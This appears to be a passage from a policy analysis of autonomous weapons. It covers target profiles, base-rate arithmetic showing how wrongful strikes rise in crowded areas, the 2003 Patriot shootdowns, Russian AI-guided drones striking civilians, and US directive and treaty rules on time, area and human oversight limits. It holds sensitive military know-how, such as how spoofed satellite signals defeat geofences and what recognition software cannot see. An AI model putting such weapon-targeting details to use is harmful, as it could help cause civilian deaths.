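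Better sensors can make the profile match the intended targets more closely. In Moyes's examples, a weapon programmed with the sounds of individual enemy ships would match almost nothing else, while one that seeks the heat of vehicle engines in general would match every car on the road. But a weapon with a strict profile will miss real targets with slightly unusual readings, such as a tank with a cold engine.

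Image-recognition software makes the profile harder to understand. Engineers train a neural network on labelled pictures until its output matches the labels, but nobody specifies which features it should use. Moyes points out that the objects it wrongly matches may not look like targets to a person, so a commander can't predict the mistakes by common sense. Testers have to find them by showing the software a wide range of civilian objects, because tests on armoured vehicles alone can't show whether it would also attack other things.

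### From radars to people

The table puts six types of target in rough order of difficulty.

| Target | What a sensor can measure | What else may match | What the readings leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-defence radar | Frequency and pulse pattern | The same model in friendly or neutral hands | Who owns it and who is nearby |
| Incoming missile | Speed, height, heading | Fast aircraft on a similar path | Whether it is friendly |
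| Warship | Radar outline, engine noise | Neutral warships, some merchant ships | Whether it has surrendered |
| Tank | Shape, heat | Friendly tanks, wrecks | Whether the crew has given up |
| Truck | Shape, heat | Most civilian trucks of that size | What it carries, and for whom |
| Person | Shape, heat, movement | Everyone | Almost everything that matters legally |

Radars are the most obvious candidates for a list of permitted targets because each model transmits a distinctive signal. The Harpy drone can therefore use a library of signals to find them, without a camera or image recognition. But the signal doesn't show who owns the radar. Russia and Ukraine both use the Soviet-designed S-300 air-defence system, so a drone set to attack S-300 radars near the front could home in on either side's. A drone that relies on these signals can also detect a radar only while it is transmitting, and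 a crew that expects an attack can switch it off.

In the first four rows, the object's military status mostly depends on what it is. A tank is a military target even when parked outside a supermarket, but a truck's status depends on how people are using it. An ordinary truck becomes a target when it carries ammunition to the front, and an army truck that serves as a marked ambulance is protected. A civilian may be attacked while taking a direct part in the fighting but not after going home. Sari argued that the machine partly verifies the target itself. It can do this only if its sensor can measure the fact that makes the object a target, and a camera can't see the cargo under a tarpaulin.

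Even a weapon that recognises every type of target on its list correctly could attack soldiers who have surrendered or whom wounds have left helpless, which the laws of war forbid. The list is written in advance and names types of objects, so it can't specify who will later surrender or be wounded. A wounded soldier still has a soldier's uniform, outline and body heat, and therefore still matches the profile. A warship whose crew has surrendered has the same engine noise as before.

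### Five targets and 95 lookalikes

Suppose an area contains 5 military trucks and 95 civilian ones that resemble them. A group of drones inspects each truck once. The software triggers a strike on 90% of the military trucks and 2% of the civilian ones. On average, the drones make

0.90 × 5 = 4.5 correct strikes

0.02 × 95 = 1.9 wrongful strikes

About 30% of the strikes (1.9 / 6.4) would wrongly hit civilians, even though the manufacturer could truthfully advertise that the software spares 98% of civilian trucks.

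In general, if there are T real targets and C lookalikes, and the software triggers a strike on a fraction h of the targets and f of the lookalikes, then

wrongful share = fC / (hT + fC)

The next table keeps the software the same and changes only the number of lookalikes.

| Setting | Real targets | Lookalikes | Correct strikes | Wrongful strikes | Wrongful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 5 | 1 | 4.5 | 0.02 | 0.4% |
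| Desert road | 5 | 10 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 4% |
| Worked example | 5 | 95 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 30% |
| Large city | 5 | 995 | 4.5 | 19.9 | 82% |

This is much of why a list can be acceptable for warships on the open sea and unacceptable for trucks in a city. It also means a test result from one place can't be assumed to hold in another. In a strait full of ferries and tankers, an anti-ship weapon could do as badly as the drones in the worked example.

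Even if the software triggered a strike on all five military trucks, the share of wrongful strikes would fall only from 30% to 28%. To cut that share to 5%, engineers would have to reduce the error rate on civilian trucks from one in 50 to about one in 400. In the city, the error rate would have to be about one in 4,200.

A second sweep of the same area is much worse than the first. On average, the first sweep leaves half a military truck and about 93 civilian ones. If the software's errors on the second sweep are independent of those on the first, the drones make 0.45 correct strikes and 1.86 wrongful ones, so about 80% of the strikes are wrongful. If the software always misidentifies the same trucks, the drones have already hit them, and a second sweep adds little. A commander who relies on a list therefore also needs a limit on time or the number of strikes, to end the search once the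 real targets are probably gone.

A single drone that attacks the first match it finds does only slightly better than the group. If it encounters the trucks in random order, it has about a 27% chance of hitting a civilian one.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Base rates of this kind mattered in the invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, the batteries had only two kinds of permitted targets. Their job was to stop ballistic missiles, and they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they hit them because the profiles for those two classes of missile were broad enough to include aircraft.

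A Patriot missile destroyed the first aircraft, a British Tornado, on the night of 22 March as it descended towards its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. The Patriot's software classified objects by their flight path and other characteristics, including whether they replied to an electronic challenge called identification friend or foe (IFF). The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among these characteristics. The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because its descent fitted the criteria and its IFF equipment, which probably had a power fault that the cockpit instruments didn't show, gave no reply.

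The inquiry called the criteria "very broad". Programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The generic list therefore exposed friendly aircraft to a risk that a list written for this war might have avoided.

The crew launched the missile themselves and had about a minute to decide. Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the system. The crew also lacked useful information. Their communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by a radio relay through another battery. They had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft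 used. The American inquiry concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules in firing, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, which Patriots shot down on 2 April, killing its pilot, Nathan White. This time the Patriots had labelled the aircraft a "tactical ballistic missile". NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that two batteries made the same mistake and that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, but the published summary did not explain the misidentification. If both batteries ran the same software, they shared its flaws, so the second battery's agreement was weak evidence that the target was a missile.

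Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, counts 11 Patriot engagements by American units in the war. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% were wrongful. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or 20,500 for each shootdown. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units had millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, so the error rate per observation was lower still. The errors were nevertheless a large share of engagements because there were so few enemy missiles to engage.

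The errors were also predictable. According to Hawley, a series of operational tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified objects, but the Army had not fully fixed the problem or covered it in operators' training. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, fixing the IFF system, and creating safe corridors for returning aircraft, which are a limit on place.

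These cases count against broad profiles, but they don't show that a person present will catch the mistake. The Tornado's crew died after a person decided to fire. People also misidentify targets without a preset list. The Department of Defense found that a strike in May 2023 had killed a civilian, Lutfi Hasan Masto, instead of the Al Qaeda target US forces believed they were attacking. A fair comparison would need error rates for both methods in the same conditions, and militaries rarely publish either.

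### What recognition software can do on a battlefield

Small drones can now carry software that recognises some targets, but only at short range. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* puts the range at about 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in good conditions. The software also constantly needs new data, presumably because camouflage, seasons and equipment change.

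Tanks are easier to recognise than people because they take up more of a camera's picture. At 1 km, a camera with a 60-degree field of view and a picture 1,920 pixels wide captures a span of about 1,150 metres, or 0.6 metres per pixel. A tank seven metres long covers about 12 pixels, and a person half a metre wide covers less than one. At 100 metres the person is about eight pixels wide, but a rifle barrel is still thinner than one pixel, and a drone flying at 50 metres per second will arrive in two seconds. A zoom lens would help, but it would show less of the surroundings.

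Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* describes recognising armoured vehicles and howitzers as very achievable, but says there is probably a lot of nuance behind broader claims. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found in June 2025 that drones with machine learning still needed people to identify targets and retrain the models.

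Most drones with machine vision use it only after an operator has picked a target. The ordinary version of Russia's Molniya drone works this way, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. If the signal drops, its software follows a moving, high-contrast object without recognising what type of object it is, and it has no list of permitted targets.

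Russia's V2U loitering munition seems to go further by selecting its own targets, according to Ukrainian military intelligence quoted in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025). Investigators have found an Nvidia Jetson Orin module inside, a small computer powerful enough for image recognition. The module reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely available neural network that draws boxes around objects in a picture and classifies each one.

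The best evidence that no operator controls the V2U drone is that those Ukraine recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other link, so nobody could have chosen their targets after launch. Those recovered in June and July had modems for mobile-phone networks. This evidence doesn't show which classes of target the drones attack or how often they are wrong, and neither Russia nor Ukraine appears to have published an error rate.

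Claims about the V2U's behaviour are weaker. CSIS reports that in May 2025 seven V2Us detected a concentration of vehicles and civilians, left their planned mission, circled, and then attacked. It takes this as evidence that the drones selected the targets themselves. But V2Us still had modems a month or two later, so an operator may have redirected these seven. If CSIS is right, either the list of permitted targets was broad enough to include a crowd or it failed to stop the drones from attacking one. Bondar and Mande are more cautious in *Defining Autonomy*, also from CSIS. They say that no fielded drone can do everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike, and that the V2U comes closest.

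An attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia provides a clearer example of a target list. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone with an experimental targeting system exploded near a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* investigation, Ukrainian experts think the drone was autonomous because it flew in a group of about six that transmitted no radio signals and had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone's computer was unencrypted, so the experts could examine its code and the types of target it had learned to recognise.

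By their account, an operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, and the software then looked for a type of object there, such as propane tanks. The drone apparently failed to get round a building and blew up nearby, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The evidence comes from one side in the war, and the *Times* did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

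If the account is accurate, the drone had limits on both place and type of target, and neither protected the people at the petrol station, who could be killed without matching the target profile. The list also included civilian property. Local officials told the *Times*, in a story that The San Juan Daily Star reprinted, that Russia was using petrol pumps and propane tanks as trial targets, along with military recruitment centres. A list restricts a weapon to the targets its author chooses, and attacking those targets may itself be unlawful.

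Ukraine has experimented with an even looser list. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, head of the drone maker Aero Center, described a single test in which quadcopters flew to the front line and then switched to a mode that attacked any target in a set area. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports that piloted drones later found a "couple" of dead Russian soldiers there. That is evidence that the drones can kill people, but not that they can tell soldiers from anyone else. Because the drones attacked any target, civilians' safety depended almost entirely on the area limit.

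### A second list, of things to spare

Designers could add a second profile that stops a strike, for instance if the camera detects an ambulance near the target. Moyes has several objections. The laws of war presume that an object is civilian unless there is evidence otherwise, whereas a list of protected things covers only those a sensor can recognise. Many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances, and their markings aren't always visible. If armies learn that a red cross stops a strike, some may paint it on ammunition trucks, which would put real ambulances at risk.

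The effect on commanders may matter more. If the software detects 95% of ambulances and holds fire, the danger to ambulances from each launch falls by a factor of 20. But if the army then launches 20 times as many weapons because it considers them safer, the total danger to ambulances is unchanged.

Moyes therefore suggests that commanders should not count on such a feature when they estimate the harm an attack may cause. This seems right, because the feature can then save lives when it works without becoming an excuse to attack in places that would otherwise be too dangerous. Moyes also accepts that some versions are easier to control, such as a ship's missile-defence gun that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire.

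### Should any profile represent people?

Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) argues for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which some governments also want. Part of the argument is moral. In Moyes's version, such a weapon reduces people to data points and kills them for having certain measurable characteristics, which dehumanises soldiers as well as civilians. Moyes does not extend this objection to every weapon that kills people, since a strike on a tank also kills the crew but the weapon's target profile describes the tank.

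There is also a practical problem, because a profile of "enemy combatants" needs some marker to identify them. Fighters may not wear uniforms, and civilians may carry rifles or wear surplus army jackets. Behaviour is unreliable too, since people dig beside roads both to lay bombs and to repair pipes. Designers may then fall back on age or sex. Moyes notes that the United States was reported to have assumed that military-age men killed in drone strikes were combatants, and fears that a weapon could use the same assumption to choose targets. A neural network could also learn such a pattern from biased training data without anyone intending it.

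Supporters of the technology reply that better sensors could make some of these weapons lawful and even reduce harm. Britain told a UN meeting in March 2019 that emerging technology could give commanders a better picture of their surroundings and allow smaller, more precise strikes. Some lawyers argue that existing law does not require a person to select each target. In their view, a weapon's legality should depend on its results, and a ban would rule out any future weapons that made fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers.

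The reply is most convincing for a place that civilians cannot enter, such as a fenced and guarded strip of border. Moyes concedes that existing law might permit a weapon that targets people there. With almost no civilians present, the base-rate problem largely disappears, but the weapon could still strike wounded or surrendering soldiers. Suppose there are 50 soldiers in the strip, 5 of whom are wounded or trying to surrender, and the weapon strikes anyone in uniform 90% of the time. On average, 4.5 of its 45 strikes, or 10%, are unlawful even though it never mistakes a civilian for a soldier.

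Software that recognised raised hands or a motionless body 80% of the time would cut this to about 2%. Engineers could lower it further by making the weapon hold fire whenever there was doubt. But the enemy would soon learn to raise their hands or lie still until the weapon had gone, so an army would have to accept a less effective weapon. Nobody has published evidence that a small drone can recognise surrender reliably through smoke, at night or in its last two seconds of flight.

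A sensor good enough to do this would remove most of the practical case for a ban, but not the moral case. People who accept the moral case would reject the weapon even if it never made a mistake. Others can point out that an artillery crew firing at coordinates doesn't see its victims as people either. But the crew chose that place and moment, and can stop firing if an observer reports a white flag.

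## What does the Pentagon's directive require?

Directive 3000.09 requires the US military to have confidence that an autonomous weapon will complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intends, but it sets no maximum for either. A commander could satisfy this rule with a weapon that searches half a country for a week, if it reliably stayed in that area and stopped on time. The directive also doesn't list approved types of target. A weapon that searches for a type of target usually needs approval from senior officials, however narrow the type is.

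### Stop or ask

Paragraph 1.2.a(1)(b) of the directive requires that testing, training and doctrine together give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon completes engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" consistent with what the commander and operator intend. The weapon must also respect other relevant constraints, which could include a minimum altitude. If it can't do all this, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

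Suppose a commander wants a drone to attack radars inside a box 10 km square between two and three o'clock, and at three the drone is still searching. If it has a working link, its operator can decide whether it carries on. Without a link, it must stop, because the directive requires it to obtain the operator's input before continuing. For a weapon that has lost its link, or never had one, the rule therefore amounts to a preset limit on time and place.

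Under the directive, stopping and asking the operator for input are equally acceptable, and an autonomous weapon does not need a communications link. The directive also does not specify how the weapon should stop, so designers can choose whether a drone disarms, flies home or destroys itself.

Either response depends on the weapon detecting a problem. A drone that follows false satellite signals may leave its preset area without detecting that it has done so, in which case it neither stops nor requests operator input.

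Another difficulty is that the directive doesn't define "engagement." If an engagement begins only when the drone picks a radar, it lasts a few seconds, and a limit on its length would restrict almost nothing. The more sensible reading is that every strike must fall inside the period and area the commander intends, which also limits how long the drone may search.

### What changed in 2023

The 2012 version of the directive set only a time limit. The 2023 version added references to a geographic area and to other constraints. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original, compared the two versions in a commentary (*NOTEWORTHY*, 2023) for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Scharre concludes that the Department of Defense can no longer field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography".

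The added limit on place matters because a time limit alone can still let a weapon travel far. A drone that flies at 180 km/h could travel 1,620 km in nine hours. Scharre's conclusion follows from the directive's text, but a weapon's bounds can still be very loose because they depend on the commander's intentions.

The same revision weakened the standard of proof. In 2012 the department's measures had to "ensure" that weapons met the requirements, but in 2023 they only had to provide sufficient confidence, which Scharre calls a softer requirement. The softer standard is arguably more realistic, because no amount of testing can guarantee that a weapon will stay within its limits.

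The amount of testing needed depends heavily on what counts as sufficient confidence. To be 95% sure that a drone breaks its limits on fewer than one flight in 100, officials would need about 300 test flights without a violation. For one flight in 1,000, they would need about 3,000. The directive doesn't specify a confidence level or an acceptable rate of violations. It assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", which Scharre expects will help settle how safe a weapon has to be.

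The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. This is reasonable for a military, but it also leaves officials to judge what level is acceptable.

Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the update, called it "not a major policy change", Breaking Defense reported in January 2023. He said the timing was due to a rule that the department must reissue, update or cancel directives every ten years.

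### Which weapons need senior approval

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

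The exemptions depend on how the military intends to use the weapon.

| Weapon and use | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a tank its crew selected | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles under its crew's supervision | No | Supervised defence against objects |
| The same gun on a crewless vessel, with a remote supervisor | No | Supervised defence of a crewless vessel |
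| Device that automatically jams enemy drones | No | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects |
| Drone that searches a preset box for one model of tank | Yes | Autonomous, with no exemption |
| Supervised gun turret that selects people as targets | Yes | The exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only objects |

The drone in the fifth row is limited to one model of tank. That is a type of target, not a specific target group, so the drone is autonomous and needs approval even if its box is small and its time limit is ten minutes. Officials may be more willing to approve it if its preset limits are tight, but they still have to review it.

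A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes also needs review. If the US military bought the Mini Harpy, which IAI sells with both, it would have to submit the drone for review even if crews planned to keep a person in the loop. But the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on whether the weapon has a mode in which it is *intended* to function autonomously. A drone whose software could run the whole mission might therefore avoid review if the military did not plan an autonomous mode for it.

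The directive forbids commanders to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the exemption unless the senior officials approve.

In 2023 the department widened the exemptions for supervised weapons. The 2012 text exempted such a weapon only if people were in the same place and could, for example, shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Scharre points out that the new text dropped this condition. A weapon that defends a base may now be elsewhere on a network, and one that defends a crewless vessel may have nobody on board. The operator must still be able to intervene, but may now depend on a link that an enemy can jam. If the link fails and the weapon keeps firing, only its preset limits restrain it.

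An exemption removes only the senior review. The time and area clause, and the duty to test, still apply to a ship's defensive gun.

### What the officials check

In the first review, the officials must verify that the weapon is *designed* to complete engagements within the intended time and area, or to stop or seek operator input if it can't. This requirement is narrower than the general rule, which allows training and doctrine to provide some of the confidence that the weapon will stay within those limits. The officials must also verify that the weapon's method of selecting targets and the military's plan for using it together account for risks to "non-targets". Government lawyers carry out a preliminary legal review.

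By the second review, the department must have shown that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgement with the weapon, tested it under realistic conditions, and set up monitoring for changes in its surroundings or its data that could cause failures. It must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The list for this review doesn't repeat the item on time and area. A weapon the Pentagon buys ready-made might go through only the second review, and the limits would then depend on the general rule and on whether the testers thought to check them.

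Approval covers a weapon for particular conditions. A modified version needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ enough to take it outside the original approval. If officials had approved a drone that attacks radars in a desert, a version that attacks trucks in a city would clearly need a new review. Adding one more radar model to the original drone's target library probably would not. Scharre considers this rule particularly consequential because it gives guidance on which changes need fresh approval.

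The rule makes sense because the same software can produce a far larger share of wrongful strikes in a city than on a desert road. Its weakness is that the part of the military that owns the weapon makes the initial decision on whether a change is substantial. A working group of officials can advise, but only when asked.

A weapon that troops put into operational use needs the second review even if it is called a prototype. Tests, exercises and experiments don't count as fielding.

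### Jamming, spoofing and realistic tests

The directive requires weapons to work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", which would include jamming and spoofing. A geofence that works only with a clear satellite signal would therefore not meet the requirement if the enemy can be expected to interfere with that signal.

Section 3 requires repeated cyber tests and a search for behaviour that designers did not anticipate. Changes made to the weapon after the first operational tests must also be tested to show that they haven't degraded critical safety features. This would apply, for instance, to a software update that accidentally disabled a timer.

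The directive doesn't prescribe particular trials. For a geofence, a convincing programme would send drones towards the boundary, feed them false signals, place targets they would normally attack just outside it, and record where each drone stopped. The Pentagon's independent testing office oversees the standards for realistic operational tests. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut this office's budget by two-thirds. That cut would make the testing rules much harder to carry out.

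The directive also requires weapons with AI to be consistent with the department's ethical principles for AI. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes a report, published in October, in which GAO, the congressional watchdog, found that the Pentagon is building AI weapons and other projects that, according to officials, don't always adhere closely to the department's AI guidelines. The finding doesn't show that any weapon broke the time and area clause.

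### Waivers and mines

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Any official who conducts the reviews can request a waiver. The directive doesn't define urgency or set a time limit on waivers.

A waiver lifts the requirement for senior officials to review the weapon and verify the listed items. The general policy still applies, so the weapon must satisfy the time and area clause, go through testing and have a legal review. But nobody at the top of the department has to confirm that it has met these requirements.

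The defence act for fiscal 2026 includes a rule on notifying Congress of such waivers. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, lists this rule among the act's most notable AI provisions. Notification lets legislators ask questions and hold hearings, but it doesn't let them veto a waiver.

The directive doesn't cover mines. A mine that waits for weeks and explodes under whatever vehicle passes doesn't have to meet the time and area clause. Limits on how long it can stay active come from the Mines Protocol and separate American landmine policy. The Protocol sets numerical limits for anti-personnel mines, while the directive sets none for any weapon it covers.

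### Is a human always in the loop?

Directive 3000.09 sets out how the military can get approval to field weapons that need no operator once activated. It does not require a human operator to be in the loop, although a Defense Department official said in June 2026 that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The Washington news outlet NOTUS reported the statement in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

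The official also said that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". If the decision to launch is the critical one, the statement is true of the Harpy and even of a mine, but most people would take it to mean that a person approves each strike.

The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define the phrase. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the right level depends on the environment in which the weapon operates. Under this standard, a commander could meet the requirement by carefully choosing a short time and an empty area, even if nobody watches the weapon afterwards.

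Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, which want a treaty requiring meaningful human control, have criticised the 2023 directive for relying on this looser standard and for allowing waivers. They also object that it binds only the Department of Defense, so it wouldn't restrict the CIA if the agency acquired autonomous weapons.

The American reply on flexibility has some merit. A ship under missile attack can't use the same procedure as a drone searching for trucks, and one fixed rule would be too strict for the ship or too lax for the drone. But a flexible standard could still include specific rules for each kind of weapon. Without them, nobody outside the Pentagon can tell whether a given weapon complies, and two officials inside it could reach opposite conclusions.

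Just Security says a natural reading of the directive is that the United States doesn't currently authorise the deployment of offensive, fully autonomous weapons. But the directive doesn't say this, and Horowitz said in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". No public report shows that the US has deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but the Pentagon hasn't denied deploying one.

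Having a person in the loop wouldn't solve every problem either, because a person can approve a strike based on a wrong label. NOTUS reports that early in the 2026 war with Iran, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. A weapon can also hit a mislabelled school while staying within its preset time and area.

### The overdue update

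The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. It also ordered annual reviews to keep up with advances in AI. As of early December 2026, there was no public report that the Pentagon had issued the update, so the 2023 text, including its time and area clause, seems to remain in force.

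The memorandum doesn't mention that clause, and the memorandum's effect on preset limits is hard to predict. It mainly aims to speed up the adoption of AI, and it criticises earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy", which could be an argument for fewer reviews. But it also requires the military's AI to be controllable, which it defines as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to take corrective action as needed. Operators can't do this during a mission if the drone has no link. Under a strict reading, the requirement would be tougher than the 2023 directive, which allows such a drone to stop by itself instead. Officials could instead decide that monitoring the results after each mission is enough.

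Some of the new rules may never become public, because the memorandum also ordered a classified annex on sensitive national security issues.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, told NOTUS that the department might move too fast without considering the consequences, and wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what the update would include. Horowitz was less worried because he expected the military to insist on weapons that work reliably. Both the military and bystanders benefit from weapons that don't stray, but their interests diverge when a tighter limit would make a weapon less effective. In the wide area search models, for example, a cap on false attacks also reduced hits on real targets.

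CSIS argues that the updated directive should also treat the software that combines sensor data and chooses what to strike as a separate weapon system. The present directive excludes systems that are not weapons. If a targeting program sent a hundred drones to a hundred places, the directive's limits would apply to each drone's flight, but it is unclear whether they would apply to the program that chose the targets.

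The Pentagon is preparing to use many more autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November about a new command that would bring together the military's scattered drone efforts. The Pentagon wants the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The memo's milestones include nominating a commander by 7 January and creating career fields for robotics.

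### What Congress might add

In June 2026, two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would put much of the directive into law. Later that week, the Republican-led Senate Armed Services Committee included largely similar language in its draft of the annual defence bill. NOTUS reported that month that the draft had not yet reached the Senate floor.

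The Coons-Reed bill copies the directive's time and area clause with a small change. The directive requires a weapon to be designed to stay within the intended limits and, if it can't, to stop or ask an operator before continuing. Under the bill, the weapon must either be designed to stay within the limits or, if it is not, stop or get operator input before continuing. A weapon with no built-in time or area limit might pass under the second alternative, and the bill doesn't specify what would make that weapon stop. The change may be a drafting accident, but a court or a Pentagon lawyer would have to apply the text as written.

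The bill is stricter in other respects. Each approval would last three years, whereas the directive gives no expiry date. Personnel would have to "consistently monitor" deployed autonomous weapons that use AI, and operators would need a way to disengage or deactivate a weapon that behaves in unintended or illegal ways. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's version also requires supervision, a means of intervention and records of how weapons select targets. It would create a repository of failures and near misses, which could eventually provide some of the error rates that are missing today.

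The bill is less successful at defining human judgement. It sets two "appropriate levels of human judgment", one for weapons that pose little or no risk to people if they fail and one for weapons that pose moderate to high risk. These levels describe how dangerous a weapon is but do not specify what a person must do. NOTUS found that the committee's text also does not explain what human judgement would involve.

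Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, warned that a policy on this technology could be out of date within six months. That is a fair objection to putting technical details into a statute, but a duty to let someone intervene doesn't depend much on which software a weapon runs. Horowitz thinks the current directive can adapt to new technology and also supports a law that makes people central to decisions about the use of force.

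The Coons-Reed bill would exempt several kinds of weapon from its policy and review requirements, including mines and supervised defensive weapons, though the directive's own rules could still apply to supervised defensive weapons. The bill also has an exception for weapons that no operator continuously monitors. To use it, the defence secretary would have to complete the review and determine that the weapon was safer and more reliable for its intended use than approved alternatives with continuous human supervision. The secretary would then notify the congressional defence committees, any one of which could block the exception by objecting within 30 days.

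Under this exception, the Pentagon would have to justify replacing a supervisor with preset limits for each weapon and each use. It would need error rates for supervised weapons and for weapons with preset limits under the same conditions, including cases where a supervisor would have called off a strike. Tests on a range can provide some of that evidence if they include civilians who arrive late and soldiers who surrender, as well as enemy vehicles.

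## What limits do governments want in a treaty?

Most governments in the treaty talks want some limits on the types of target an autonomous weapon may attack and on where and how long it may operate. Many also want a limit on the number of strikes. The governments have not agreed to make any of these limits compulsory, and none of the main proposals sets a maximum number of hours, kilometres or strikes. In September 2026 their experts removed the limit on strikes from the shared text, and in November a conference did not decide whether the final text will be legally binding.

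The talks take place under the CCW, the convention that also contains the Mines Protocol. Decisions need consensus, as they did in the failed talks on anti-vehicle mines, so any one of the 128 parties can block them. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the present expert group to a 2016 decision.

### From a research report to a draft

In their 2020 report on autonomy, SIPRI and the ICRC described three ways to keep control of an autonomous weapon. The user can restrict what it may strike, for how long and over what area. The user can also control the surroundings, for instance with an exclusion zone, or have a person supervise the weapon. SIPRI and the ICRC expected militaries to combine these measures to suit the weapon and where it is used.

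In May 2021 the ICRC used this analysis to recommend binding rules. It wanted to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people. It recommended limiting the types of target for all others, such as allowing only objects that are military by nature, as well as the duration, area and scale of use. It also wanted to limit the situations in which militaries use them, for example to those where no civilians are present. Someone would still have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off in time.

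The United States and several allies, including Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, instead presented limits as ways to comply with existing law in papers of 2022 and 2023. They listed possible safeguards, including self-destruct and self-deactivation devices, but would let each state choose the measures that suited its weapon. The 2023 paper was written as draft articles but still left this choice to states.

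The expert group agreed on similar language in an earlier consensus report, apparently from 2023. According to Digital Watch, the group agreed that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations. In November 2023 governments told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The last phrase postponed the question of whether the text would be binding, so supporters and opponents of a treaty could work on it together.

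### What the December 2025 draft contains

The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), a draft dated 18 December 2025, includes all four limits. Under the draft, states "should" ensure human judgement and control through several measures. These include restricting the scale of the operation, including "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements", and keeping the weapon inside "a defined perimeter" and using it only against "military objects".

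This wording leaves states a lot of freedom. "Should" makes the limits a recommendation, and the list begins with "inter alia" (among other things), so a state could rely on other measures. The limits are meant to let the people responsible "adequately" anticipate and control the weapon's effects. The draft has no test for adequacy and assigns nobody to judge it, so each military would presumably assess its own weapons.

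Suppose a crew sends a Harpy drone over a large region for its full nine hours, with every enemy radar model in its library. Its fuel limits the duration, its flight plan limits the area, its library limits the type of target, and its single warhead limits it to one engagement. A government could argue that this mission already has all four limits. Another might object that nobody could adequately anticipate the effects over a populated region, but the draft wouldn't settle the dispute.

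The draft also doesn't clearly require supervision. It says states should ensure that weapons can be "deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate self-destruct" or similar mechanisms. Because of the "and/or", a timer could replace an off switch, so a drone with no link to its operator could meet this requirement. The Mines Protocol similarly lets armies choose between timers and guards for mines placed by hand.

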